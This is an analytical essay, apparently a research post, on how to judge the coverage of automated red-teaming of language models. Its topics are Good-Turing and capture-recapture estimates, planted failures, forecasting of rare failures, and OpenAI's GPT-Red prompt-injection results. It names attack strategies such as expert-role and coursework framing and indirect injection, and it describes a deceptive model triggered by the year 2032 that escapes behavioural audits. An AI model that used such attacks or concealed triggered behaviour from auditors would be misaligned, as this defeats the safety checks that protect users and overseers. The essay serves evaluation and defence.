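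Attackers trained with the propensity bound did almost as badly as ordinary ones on these single requests. But when Burzyński and colleagues trained one attacker on eight requests together, the propensity bound gave the best results. Against one model, the attacker trained this way succeeded on 60% of attempts at 39 new requests, compared with 44% for their own method and 7% for ordinary training. So when an attacker finds nothing, the reason may be a detail of its training rather than the strength of the tested model.

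### Good-Turing estimates

A developer can estimate how much of an attacker's output belongs to families that have not appeared yet. The method takes its name from Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good:

unseen share ≈ (number of families seen exactly once) / (number of successes)

This works because, when we set aside one success at random, its family is missing from the rest only if that family occurred once. The share of successes whose family occurred only once therefore estimates the chance that the next success will belong to a new family.

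Suppose one family makes up 99% of an attacker's successes, and a hundred rare families make up 0.01% each. A sample of 1,024 successes will contain about ten of the rare families, nine of them only once. Dividing the number of families seen once by the sample size gives an estimate of the share of successes that come from unseen families, which here is 9/1,024, or about 0.9%. This matches the true share of the 90 missing families, but it doesn't reveal how many are missing. One missing family with a 0.9% share, or 900 with 0.001% each, would also make up 0.9%.

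The estimate also covers only the prompts this attacker would write if the run continued. Mode collapse therefore makes it more reassuring. If the attacker has collapsed onto family A, no family appears just once, so the estimate is zero even if many other families would work.

The method also needs a sensible definition of a family. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* counted 98 distinct strategies in GPT-4o-mini's 100 runs. At least 96 of them occurred only once, so by this method roughly 96% of further runs would use a new strategy. But the paper counts each exact sequence of attack phases as a separate strategy, so most of the new ones could be kinds of attack already seen.

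To estimate the unseen share, researchers would have to publish how many verified families appeared only once, because the number of distinct strategies is not enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 48 distinct strategies in 100 runs. Anywhere from 0 to 47 of them could have appeared only once, so the unseen share could be anywhere from 0% to 47%. The successes should also come from one fixed version of the attacker, because those saved during training come from a distribution that kept changing.

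### Capture-recapture between two attackers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two attackers can take the place of the two catches. If the first finds a families, the second finds b, and m families appear in both lists, then

estimated total = a·b/m

For example, suppose attacker X finds 20 families, attacker Y finds 15, and 10 appear in both lists. Y found half of the families that X found. If Y also found half of all families, there are 30 in total. Together they found 25, so about 5 are missing.

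This reasoning requires the attackers to find families independently. If family i has probability x_i of being found by X and y_i of being found by Y, then with many families the estimate comes out near

true total × (mean x · mean y) / (mean x · mean y + covariance of x and y)

When the families that are hard for one attacker are also hard for the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 60 families, and each attacker finds 90% of the easier half and 10% of the harder half. Each finds about 30, with 24.6 in common, so the estimated total is 36.6. Together they find 35.4. They therefore seem to have missed only about one family, when they have actually missed about 25.

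Attackers that resemble each other are likely to share blind spots. Burzyński and colleagues inspected successful prompts from attackers they had trained separately, with different random seeds and for different requests, and found similar strategies. The prompts often gave the tested model an expert role and presented the request as teaching or coursework. All the attackers had started from the same 9-billion-parameter model. Using the same judge also creates shared blind spots, because no attacker can get credit for a failure that the judge doesn't recognise.

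A human team and a trained attacker would make a better pair for estimating the total number of attack strategies. OpenAI reported that the attacker it trained against its Atlas browser agent used strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign. The company did not say how many strategies each side found or how many both found, so readers cannot estimate the total from its report.

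### Planted failures

Researchers can directly measure what an attacker misses if they plant the failures themselves. They train several bad behaviours into a model, run the attacker without giving it information about them, and count how many it finds. For example, an attacker might find 16 of 20 planted failures and 40 natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the estimated number of natural failures is 40/0.8, or 50. With only 20 planted failures, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 58% to 92%, so the number of natural failures could be from about 43 to 69.

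The weak point is the assumption that planted failures are as hard to find as naturally occurring ones. Researchers can only plant failures they have thought of, and the training method they use to plant a behaviour affects how easily an auditor finds it.

An auditor can also miss failures that it shares with the tested model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment with two planted quirks, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines in military contexts. The researchers built one auditing model from a model with the food quirk and another from a model with the submarine quirk. Each auditor described in words the internal activations of models with either quirk as those models answered unrelated prompts. Each auditor detected only the quirk it did not share.

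These auditors read activations and did not write attacks, so the result may not apply to attackers. If it does, a developer who builds an attacker from an earlier version of the tested model could miss the faults that the two versions share. Researchers could test this by planting the same failure in both the attacker and the tested model.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be from a much smaller sample. Their method works as follows:

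1. Draw prompts from the deployment's distribution and measure each one's failure probability r(x), which can be tiny.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log r(x)).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to one prompt in 10,000, or one in a million.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log r for the worst prompt by a constant. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

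The tests used requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances, and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts, made from samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key word as a failure, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

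Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even when each prompt is unlikely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, at least one failure is almost certain.

Unlike the lower bound, these forecasts can be too high as well as too low. They also assume that the small sample and the deployment have the same distribution of prompts, and Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt. The line also cannot account for a family of prompts that behaves differently from everything in the sample. If one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a family that always works, a sample of 1,000 will miss that family 99% of the time, and then none of the ten highest scores will come from it.

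A trained attacker can find failures that random prompts would almost never produce, but Jones and colleagues point out that it can miss a behaviour by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck on a poor solution. It can also find failures too rare to matter in practice.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, want to estimate such probabilities without having to find an example. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, aim to estimate the total probability of all failure-causing inputs under a stated distribution, whereas adversarial training searches for one such input and then trains on it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An attacker whose prompts never suggest that date would miss this failure. Hilton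 argues that for such cases, methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than methods that only observe its behaviour. So far the experiments have used only transformers with one to four layers and failures that consist of a single token, which is far short of auditing a commercial model.

### What laboratories infer from falling success rates

OpenAI concludes from the results of GPT-Red, its attacker model, that its models have become more robust. The company built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, trained it against earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5, and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with each release. When GPT-Red places its attacks in the user's own message, a method known as direct prompt injection, just 0.05% of them succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol.

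GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 clearly rarely succeed, but the 0.05% success rate is an average over attempts. Every scenario might resist 1,999 of 2,000 attempts, or one scenario in 2,000 might fail every time. GPT-Red also did not train against GPT-5.6, although it could test and revise draft attacks during a test run.

The GPT-Red paper includes harder tests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back several datasets and all of agentic coding from training. The model's robustness on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.05%, because some of the remaining failures are labelling errors and the tests used indirect injections, hidden in web pages or files. They still suggest that the repairs only partly extend to new attacks and settings.

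OpenAI also ran into mode collapse. Attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so the company trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. The attacks that an early version found on some of nine models often failed on the others, which is evidence that it adapted to each model. OpenAI relies on its own reading of the attacks as evidence of variety within a single scenario. GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios in a prompt injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to the paper that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

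Whether a falling success rate is evidence of safety depends on how varied the attacker is. Suppose a developer repairs family A and wants to know whether the repair also fixed B and C. An attacker that writes only A will score 0% either way, so its result is no evidence about B or C. If neither was fixed, the attacker that followed reward alone, which writes B 0.075% of the time and C 0.007%, would still have a 43% chance of no successes in 1,024 prompts. An attacker that kept the three families in their original proportions would succeed about 100 times in the same number of prompts.

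| Result | Valid inference | Invalid inference |
|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds, and a person confirms it | The failure exists | Users will often encounter it |
| Attacks from earlier tests no longer work | The model resists those prompts | The model resists other wordings of them |
| The same attacker succeeds less often | The families it writes often are less dangerous | The families it rarely writes are less dangerous |
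| Attacks and settings kept out of training also fail | The repairs extend to what the developer held back | The repairs extend to attacks nobody has thought of |
| A new attacker, trained against the repaired model, finds little | This method finds little with this much computing power | Another method or a person would find little |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) documents defences that had reported near-zero attack success rates but failed against stronger attackers. OpenAI does not claim that its models are immune, and wrote of Atlas that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Still, some of its language is easy to misread. Its claim to have improved GPT-5.6's coverage of universal jailbreaks (single prompts that unlock many forbidden requests) refers only to those its automated red-teaming had found.

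For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested known jailbreaks and also ran new rounds of red-teaming with its latest internal attackers. The new rounds are stronger evidence because they could reveal attacks that earlier rounds missed. If OpenAI built those attackers from a close relative of Astra, as it built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, any blind spots they share with Astra could remain hidden no matter how many rounds it runs.
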